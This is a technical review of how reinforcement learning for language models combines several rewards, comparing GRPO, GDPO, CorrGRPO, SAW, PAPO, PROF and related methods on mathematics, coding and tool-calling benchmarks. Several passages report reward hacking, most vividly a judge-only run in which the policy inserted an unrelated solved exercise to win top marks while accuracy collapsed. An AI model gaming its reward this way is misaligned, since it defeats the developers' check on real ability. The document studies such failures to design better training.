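For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO eliminated most long responses with almost no loss of accuracy on AIME, while GRPO lost 6.7 points. For the other two models, GDPO's average lead over GRPO was less than a point. GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, equal in one and less accurate in four, although Liu and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms GRPO. It had fewer responses over the length limit in all 15, which fits the calculation above, in which normalization penalizes a rare violation heavily.

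AIME accuracy also fell below its starting level for all three models under both methods. Even with GDPO, it fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Better normalization did not remove the conflict between a short length limit and hard problems.

In separate experiments on tool calling, where a model has to call outside programs in a required format, Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 76.3% of responses were in the correct format with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without the division. They attribute the 0% result to unstable training. The scale of the rewards may also have mattered, because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

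### Changing the weight and changing the condition

When accuracy falls, the usual response is to lower the weight on the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the experiment with gating, so that only correct answers earned the length reward. The table gives AIME accuracy, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in parentheses.

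| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.50 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Without gating, halving the weight hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy optimises for the easier reward unless its weight is very small.

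Normalisation probably helps explain why Liu and colleagues saw a clear rise in long responses on AIME only at a length weight of 0.25. Under GRPO, the weight cancels in every group where all the answers are right. The training settings list a filter based on total reward, which would keep such groups if some responses were over the limit. Under GDPO, when one response in 16 is too long, halving the weight cuts the gap in the length part of the advantage from 4.13 to 2.07, still slightly more than the gap between right and wrong answers when half are right. At a weight of 0.25, the length gap falls to about 1.

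Gating had a much larger effect. With GDPO at full weight, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Wrong answers no longer earned a reward for being short, and the policy used the extra length on some hard problems. Correctness also dipped much less at the start of training.

Gating and normalisation worked best together. At full weight, gating left GRPO's average over the five benchmarks at 68.3% but raised GDPO's from 68.8% to 70.4%. Gated GRPO reached 70.6% with a weight of 0.25, but about 20% of its responses were too long, compared with 5% for gated GDPO at full weight. GDPO's main benefit here was therefore a better trade-off between length and accuracy.

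These differences are fairly small for a test of 30 problems. Gating raised GDPO's AIME score by 4.6 points, or about 1.4 problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs for tool calling but not for mathematics.

### Criticisms and refinements of GDPO

Under GDPO, small differences can still dominate groups in which every answer is right. In an example from *CONCUR* (2026), eight responses are all correct, and one scores slightly lower on an extra reward. Normalization of the kind GDPO uses gives that response −2.47, however small the difference. In a second group, four responses are right and earn the full extra reward, and four are wrong and, because of gating, get none of it. By the same formula, each wrong answer gets −1.87. Training therefore discourages a right answer with a trivial flaw more strongly than a wrong answer. GRPO has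 the same problem, giving −2.47 and −0.94 in the two cases.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *SAW*. Once a policy has mastered one reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise, and GDPO scales them up to the same size as the differences in a reward the policy is still learning. In their four-rollout example, noise of ±0.05 becomes ±1.41, which reverses the ranking of two responses. GRPO can fail too, because noise in one reward can cancel a small but real difference in another. This criticism applies mainly to graded scores, such as those from a process reward model. Once a policy has mastered an exact 0-or-1 reward, every response earns the same score, so there are no differences to magnify.

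Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum of rewards and change only the number that divides it:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_m \rho_{km}} + \epsilon}$$

Each r_k already includes its weight, ρ_km is the correlation between rewards k and m within the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a reward with a wide range can't dominate the denominator. The formula also keeps the effect of a small weight small. For example, when every answer is right, only the extra reward varies, the correlations add up to 1, and rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 give advantages of ±0.005.

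Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes to write programs, using seven rewards. The average pass rate on four coding benchmarks with GDPO was within 0.2 points of the rate with GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. With CorrGRPO, the average was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. They did not test CorrGRPO on mathematics.

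The printed formula has a weakness when two rewards conflict completely. If every right answer in a group is too long and every wrong one is short, the correlation between correctness and brevity is −1, and the correlations in the denominator add up to zero. If the two rewards have different weights, the numerator is not zero, so the advantages become enormous unless the code limits them.

### Mixing step rewards and answer rewards

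These problems make it hard to predict the effect of a mixture from its weights alone. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried several mixtures directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO with five rollouts per problem and the reward

$$R = \lambda\,R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda)\,R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Their process reward needed no trained model. A program compared the calculations in each response with those in GSM8K's worked solution and returned the share of steps that matched. Responses with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the worked solution received a penalty.

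| Reward | Test accuracy | Reasoning judged valid | Deviation from reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training, direct answers) | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.40% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.30% | not reported | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |

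Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy of the four conditions tested, ten points above rewarding only the answer. But it also gave the fewest solutions with reasoning judged valid, 10 of 45 (22%), compared with 18 of 45 for rewarding only the answer. The paper's abstract reports that rewarding only the steps led to better steps and less deviation in length, which contradicts its results table.

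The process reward may partly explain this pattern. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the final answer, so the process reward usually checks the answer and adds partial credit for intermediate numbers. This helps a small model that often fails. But the program only matches numbers, so it gives full credit to a correct calculation surrounded by contradictions or repetition. Palandye and colleagues found that the process-only model sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. The method also requires a worked solution for every problem and can penalize a valid solution that uses different steps.

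One result doesn't fit this explanation. On the 45 questions, the share of steps that matched the reference fell from 79% before training to 64% after process-only training, although this share was the main part of the reward.

The result for the mixture that gives the process reward a weight of 0.1 is also hard to explain. It scored 4.5 points lower than the outcome reward alone, a difference of 59 questions out of 1,319. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. But in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, normalisation cancels the 0.1 weight and the process reward alone decides the advantages, as it does in process-only training, which worked best. Any conflict would therefore have to arise in groups with both right and wrong answers. The low score could also be due to chance, since they trained each model only once and treat even the ten-point gap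 as indicative. The study supports partial credit for small models on easy problems, but it doesn't establish which mixture is best.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, tested an equal mixture of correctness and a very different process reward. They split each response into steps, group steps of similar meaning into clusters, and link two clusters when a step in one directly follows a step in the other. The structure reward is

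$$R_{\text{structure}} = \frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1 + L}$$

C measures how often two neighbors of a cluster are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two clusters. The reward is therefore higher for reasoning that returns to several connected kinds of work than for reasoning that follows one long chain. It doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct.

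They trained Qwen3-4B on past AIME problems. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.5% before training.

| Reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Structure | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| Half of each | 71.1% | 71.6% |

The mixture was slightly better than either reward alone with PPO and slightly worse with GRPO. These differences are all below one point and come from single runs, so they show neither a benefit nor a conflict. A wrong answer could never score higher than a right one, because a right answer earned at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5. The mixture also had little room to help, since each reward alone had raised this model's accuracy by about the same amount. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rewarding correct answers added 4.6 points and rewarding structure only 2.0, but Wang and colleagues did not test the mixture on that model.

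### Changing the weights during training

The right balance may change as the policy learns. He and colleagues recalculate the weights for every batch from each reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{std}(r_k)/\text{mean}(r_k)}{\sum_m \text{std}(r_m)/\text{mean}(r_m)}$$

Suppose 98% of responses have the right format and 40% have the right answer. The coefficients of variation are 0.14 and 1.22, so format gets a weight of 0.10 and correctness 0.90. If the share of right answers later rises to 98%, the two weights become equal.

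This rule, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), favors whichever reward the policy rarely earns, regardless of the designer's priorities. Designers can multiply its weights by their own to reflect those priorities. Adding a constant to a reward also changes its weight, because the constant shifts the mean but not the standard deviation. In tool calling, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one. With GDPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.0 points. SAW also raised scores in summarization, but He and colleagues did not test it on mathematics or with more than two rewards. It added less than 3% to training time.

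A designer can also fix the schedule in advance. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) train models to turn an image into a short list of facts and answer a question from that list. The penalty for a long list starts at zero and rises steadily, so the model can learn to write a useful list before it has to shorten it. A similar schedule might reduce the early dip in correctness that Liu and colleagues saw with a length limit. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with GDPO were about 2% more accurate than those trained with GRPO, but that comparison tests the normalisation, not the schedule.

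Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, lowered a weight instead. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, a task that can take dozens of turns. One language model scored the finished work and another scored each turn, and the algorithm normalized the two scores separately. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on the turn scores, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent inspected more footage and reasoned at greater length, but often ran out of budget before delivering a result.

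| Training | Overall score | Runs cut off by a budget | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Outcome and process, weight lowered to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

In the last run, Zhao and colleagues lowered the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent kept some of the useful habits from early training, and its score rose above that of outcome-only training. Most of the gain came from the longest of the four kinds of task, where it scored 0.293, against 0.201 for outcome-only training. On the other three, it averaged 0.568, against 0.559. They chose the interval after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so another task would need its own trial run.

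Whether it makes sense to raise or lower the weight of an extra reward during training depends on the reward's purpose. A step reward is usually a means to better answers, so a designer can remove it once it has helped the policy learn. A reward for brevity or for a particular language encourages behavior that the designer still wants at the end of training. If its weight falls to zero, training on the outcome reward alone may undo that behavior.

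## Paying the extra reward only for correct answers, or using it only to choose training examples

The effect of a fixed weight varies from group to group, so some designers restrict where an extra reward applies instead of adjusting its weight. They either gate the reward so that it counts only among correct answers, or use it as a filter to choose which responses to train on, in which case the policy learns from the outcome reward alone.

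### Simple gates

*What Broke & Why* describes a run outside mathematics that added rewards for desired behavior to a reward for correctness. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. According to the guide, changing the reward weights would only move the exploit elsewhere, because the policy could still get the behavior rewards with a wrong answer. It recommends giving those rewards only when the answer is correct.

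Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used such a gate to train a model to write programs:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{outcome}} \cdot R_{\text{process}}$$

R_outcome is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and R_process is a trained model's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% on coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training without R_process and 58.5% after training with it. The team also reports gains in mathematics from counting R_process only when the answer is correct.

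*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared versions with and without a gate on problems that mostly ask for proofs. A judge model decided whether each proof was right and also rated its reasoning. Accuracy was 39.1% when the two scores were added, 41.3% when wrong answers could earn a reduced reward, and 45.7% when they earned nothing. The test had only 46 problems, so the difference was between 18, 19 and 21 correct answers. A more useful result is that, without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses got at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning, so an ungated reward would often have given them credit.

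### A judge model as the only reward

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) first tested training without any check on the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. A 20-billion-parameter judge model read the problem, a reference solution and the response, then scored the reasoning 1, 0.5 or 0 on a scale adapted from DeepSeekMath-V2. In one run, this score was the only reward.

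Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Responses then became much longer because longer ones scored higher, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. The judge's average score kept rising and reached its maximum of 1 by step 1,000.

One problem was to find all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. The only solution is 1, and the untrained model found it in all three attempts. At step 1,000 of the judge-only run, all three responses worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then switched to the same short, unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it neatly, and answered 2. The policy had apparently learned that the judge scored such text highly, even though the judge had a reference solution for comparison.

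Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome reward prevented the collapse, since wrong answers then received no reward. But it barely improved accuracy, which peaked at 46.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the outcome reward alone.

### Comparing right answers only with each other

PAPO, short for Process-Aware Policy Optimization, normalizes correctness and quality separately and then adds the two advantages:

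$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \frac{s_i - \text{mean}_C(s)}{\text{std}_C(s)}$$

Here r is the outcome reward, s is the judge's score and C is the set of right answers in the group. Wrong answers get only the first part, and so does a right answer if it is the only right one in its group. The table shows a group of four answers, with the advantages from the multiplied reward for comparison.

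| Response | Judge's score | Outcome part | Quality part | PAPO | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound reasoning | 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.51 |
| Right, minor errors | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | not used | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | not used | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |

The multiplied reward still makes the flawed right answer more likely. PAPO leaves it alone and reinforces the sound one more strongly.

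PAPO also produces updates from groups in which every answer is right. If four right answers have quality scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, for example, the outcome part of each advantage is zero, but the quality part is +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. With the outcome reward alone, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as the policy learned to solve more of the problems on every attempt. With PAPO, the share stayed at about 44%.

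This extra signal can't explain why PAPO beat multiplying the rewards. When every answer is right, multiplying by the outcome reward changes nothing, so GRPO with the multiplied reward gives exactly the same advantages as PAPO. The difference must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where PAPO separates good and poor reasoning more sharply.

With the outcome reward alone, accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0% by step 1,090. PAPO reached 51.3%, and a version that normalized quality over the whole group, scoring wrong answers as 0, reached 49.6%. Most of the improvement over the multiplied reward therefore came from normalizing the two signals separately, and the rest came from leaving wrong answers out of the quality normalization.

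In larger groups, separate normalization can rank a right answer below the wrong ones. Suppose eight of 16 answers are right, and seven of those eight get the same quality score while one gets a lower score. That answer's correctness part is 1 and its quality part is −2.65, so its total is −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. With groups of eight, as in these experiments, a right answer always stays above the wrong ones. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces a different method, also called PAPO, which combines the advantages so that the extra reward can't lift a response that the main reward disfavors above one that it favors.

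### How well the PAPO results hold up

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks over three training runs with different random seeds. The Qwen3 runs used DAPO instead of GRPO.

| Starting model | Outcome only | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.5% | 52.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 58.1% | 62.5% |

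This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most combined rewards, because the gain appeared in every model, including one from outside the Qwen family. The gain also remained with DAPO, which already discards groups whose rewards are all the same.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether any signal that distinguishes among correct answers would work in place of the judge's score. They substituted a random number or response length and measured accuracy on OlympiadBench.

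| Signal added to the outcome reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score, right answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score with three levels, right answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

The judge's score therefore contains useful information. Limiting the reward to correct answers also matters. In the last two rows, a length reward gave a temporary gain and then a modest loss when limited to correct answers, but destroyed the policy when applied to all answers.

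The judge agreed with the majority of three human graders on 94.6% of 332 MATH-500 solutions with correct answers. A judge that gave every solution full marks would have agreed on about 72%. However, these solutions came from the model before training. The collapse run shows that a policy can learn to write text that the same judge misgrades, so agreement at the start is weak evidence of agreement at step 1,000. With PAPO, responses on OlympiadBench grew to about 4,600 tokens. The longer reasoning may have been useful, but the judge may also have scored longer solutions higher among those with correct answers.

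The quality signal can also stop distinguishing between responses. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that this happens with a fixed set of grading criteria once the policy satisfies all of them, so it updates the criteria during training. In PAPO, using a larger judge that scored responses on five levels instead of three raised OlympiadBench accuracy from 51.3% to 54.7%, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the finer scale from that of the larger judge.

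### Choosing which responses to train on

Ye and colleagues, whose counterfeit-coin example showed how a right answer can hide bad reasoning, developed the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), which keeps the process score out of the reward.

1. Sample eight responses to a problem and check each answer.
2. Average the PRM's step scores for each response. If a right answer has only one step, or 30 or more, subtract 10 so that it ranks last.
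3. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. Decide how many of each to keep, so that the total is four and the split is as even as possible.
5. Keep the right answers with the highest averages. One version, PROF-POS, chooses the wrong answers at random. The other, PROF-BOTH, keeps those with the lowest averages.
6. Train on the four remaining responses with GRPO and the ordinary outcome reward.

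Suppose five responses are right, with averages of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and three are wrong, with averages of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. PROF-BOTH keeps the right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 and the wrong ones at 0.50 and 0.30. Their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the exact scores. The right answer at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.70 have no effect on the update. (The formula printed in the paper would keep the wrong answers with the highest averages, which contradicts the accompanying text.)

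Unlike PAPO, this filter can't learn from a problem that the policy always solves, because the four responses it keeps are then all right.

The table compares PROF with the outcome reward alone and with a blend that adds the average step score to the outcome reward. The figures are average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Blend | Outcome only | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
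| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.3% | 37.2% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.7% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending the process reward model (PRM) scores into the reward lowered accuracy on all three models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed and responses became full of repetitive steps. The same PRM was useful as a filter for training examples, so its scores contained information that direct optimization failed to use.

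The gains from filtering are small. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PROF-BOTH beat the outcome reward by 1.9 points on the three larger benchmarks and 6.5 on AMC23, but trailed it by 3.1 on AIME 2024. PROF-POS's smaller lead came entirely from AIME. On Llama, PROF-BOTH did worse than the outcome reward. The PRM was trained on Qwen's solutions, and Ye and colleagues suggest that randomly choosing which wrong answers to train on is safer when the PRM is less reliable.

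Some simpler filters did not work. Choosing responses at random, with the same balance of right and wrong answers, was only slightly better than GRPO. Choosing them by the number of steps averaged 47.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The way step scores were combined mattered less in the filter than in a reward. Ranking responses by their lowest step score reached 50.9% and ranking by the sum reached 50.6%, although policies trained to maximize such a sum had collapsed.

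### Whether filtering improves the reasoning

When Ye and colleagues removed the half of the base model's right answers with the lowest PRM scores, they removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from removing a random half. This filter would lower the flawed share of right answers only from 26.28% to about 18%.

They also compared the finished models on problems that both PROF and GRPO solved. They sampled eight continuations from the end of each step and counted how many reached the right answer. PROF's solutions had a higher success rate on all five benchmarks, with gaps from 9.2% on MATH-500 to 37.4% on Minerva. As with Math-Shepherd's labels, this suggests that the steps are useful but not that they are valid. The difference was much smaller in the direct audit, which found flaws in 6% of right answers instead of 8%.

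A filter also leaves an incentive to raise the PRM's score. The policy is more likely to learn from a correct answer that scores well, so training still favors whatever the PRM overrates. When Ye and colleagues kept four responses but sampled more to choose from, accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to reward hacking. With PROF-POS, it began only after 12 samples.

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) filter out a different fault, padding, in which the model keeps reasoning after it could already have given the right answer. They trained a small classifier to detect padding from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the starting model. During reinforcement learning, a right answer with too much padding gets neither reward nor penalty. On 500 grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 77.8% with GRPO to 83.0%, and reasoning was 19% shorter. But the classifier had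 flagged only about three of the 500 GRPO solutions, so less padding can hardly explain the gain in accuracy. On a coding benchmark, flagged responses fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, but accuracy at the end of training was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO.

There appear to be no independent replications of PAPO or PROF. In the closest test of filtering, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues discarded responses with unstable PRM scores from groups of four. The resulting policy reached 63.0% on MATH-500, averaged over ten runs, while training on outcomes alone with eight rollouts reached 68.4%. PROF samples extra responses before discarding any, so this result is stronger evidence against filtering small groups than against PROF.

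### Good reasoning that ends in a slip

Like the outcome reward, a gate gives no credit for sound steps that lead to a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues found the same problem in programs, where a well-reasoned solution can fail because of a missing import. PROF-BOTH partly avoids this problem because it is likely to exclude a wrong answer with a high process score from the update instead of penalizing it.

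*VeriGate* does the opposite, using step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. At the start, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every answer wrong on 45.6% of the MATH training problems. With VeriGate, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 27.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for GRPO, 26.6% for Dr. GRPO without step scores, and 21.7% when step scores replaced the verifier on every problem. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

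This protects the ranking wherever the verifier distinguishes between responses, but on the hardest problems the policy learns from the PRM alone, and PRMs are least reliable there. *VeriGate* also credits each step with the sum of its own and all later scores, so a wrong solution with more steps can earn more. Gan and colleagues tested seven PRMs with the same gate, and most gave no clear benefit.

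Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, who use PRM scores on the wrong answers in every group, also tested their method without subtracting the average score. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, slightly below the result of training on outcomes alone. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, their method scored higher than an outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on AMC23 (57.0% against 66.0%).

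The survey by Liu and colleagues describes another option, VPPO, which uses a PRM to find the first error in a failed solution. Training then rewards the steps before the error and penalizes those after it.

### Gates that favor a less accurate method

Like the gate in the earlier example of long and short reasoning, PAPO can still favor a less accurate method. Suppose a policy tries two methods on a problem, five times each. The first is always right, but the judge gives it 0.5 because it skips some details. The second is right three times out of five, and the judge gives those correct solutions full marks.

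| Method | Right answers | Judge's score when right | Average outcome part | Average quality part | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, less detailed | 5 of 5 | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.77 | −0.27 |
| Unreliable, fully explained | 3 of 5 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.77 | +0.27 |

The update favors the method that fails 40% of the time. A designer who wants complete solutions may accept this, but if the judge gives a valid method low scores, the policy loses accuracy with no benefit. Accuracy rose in the reported experiments, so sound reasoning and correct answers must usually have occurred together.

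Even when only correct answers receive a bonus, a large enough bonus can favor a less accurate policy. In *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, a correct answer receives 0.25, plus as much as 0.86 for matching the reference steps. A policy that was correct only 30% of the time but always matched the steps would average 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a policy that was always correct but used different steps. *SAIL-RL* (2025), also for models that process images, multiplies the scores for the answer and the reasoning. If a judge wrongly rejects an unusual but valid solution, its correct answer therefore receives only format points.

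### What the extra scoring costs

PROF samples twice as many responses as the GRPO runs it is compared with. Ye and colleagues also tried PROF with RAFT++, a simpler algorithm that trains only on correct answers. Average accuracy was 35.3% with four responses, 37.8% with eight, and 39.3% with eight filtered down to four, so more than half of the gain came with the extra responses. In a comparison with GRPO at equal estimated compute, including the PRM, filtering still led by almost two points, with the clearest gains on the hardest problems.

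Gating can save computation, because wrong answers don't need a quality score. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) rewards responses whose effect on the model's parameters resembles that of expert solutions, and it computes this compute-intensive bonus only for correct answers. Gating saves the most computation early in training, when most responses are wrong, and saves less as the policy improves.
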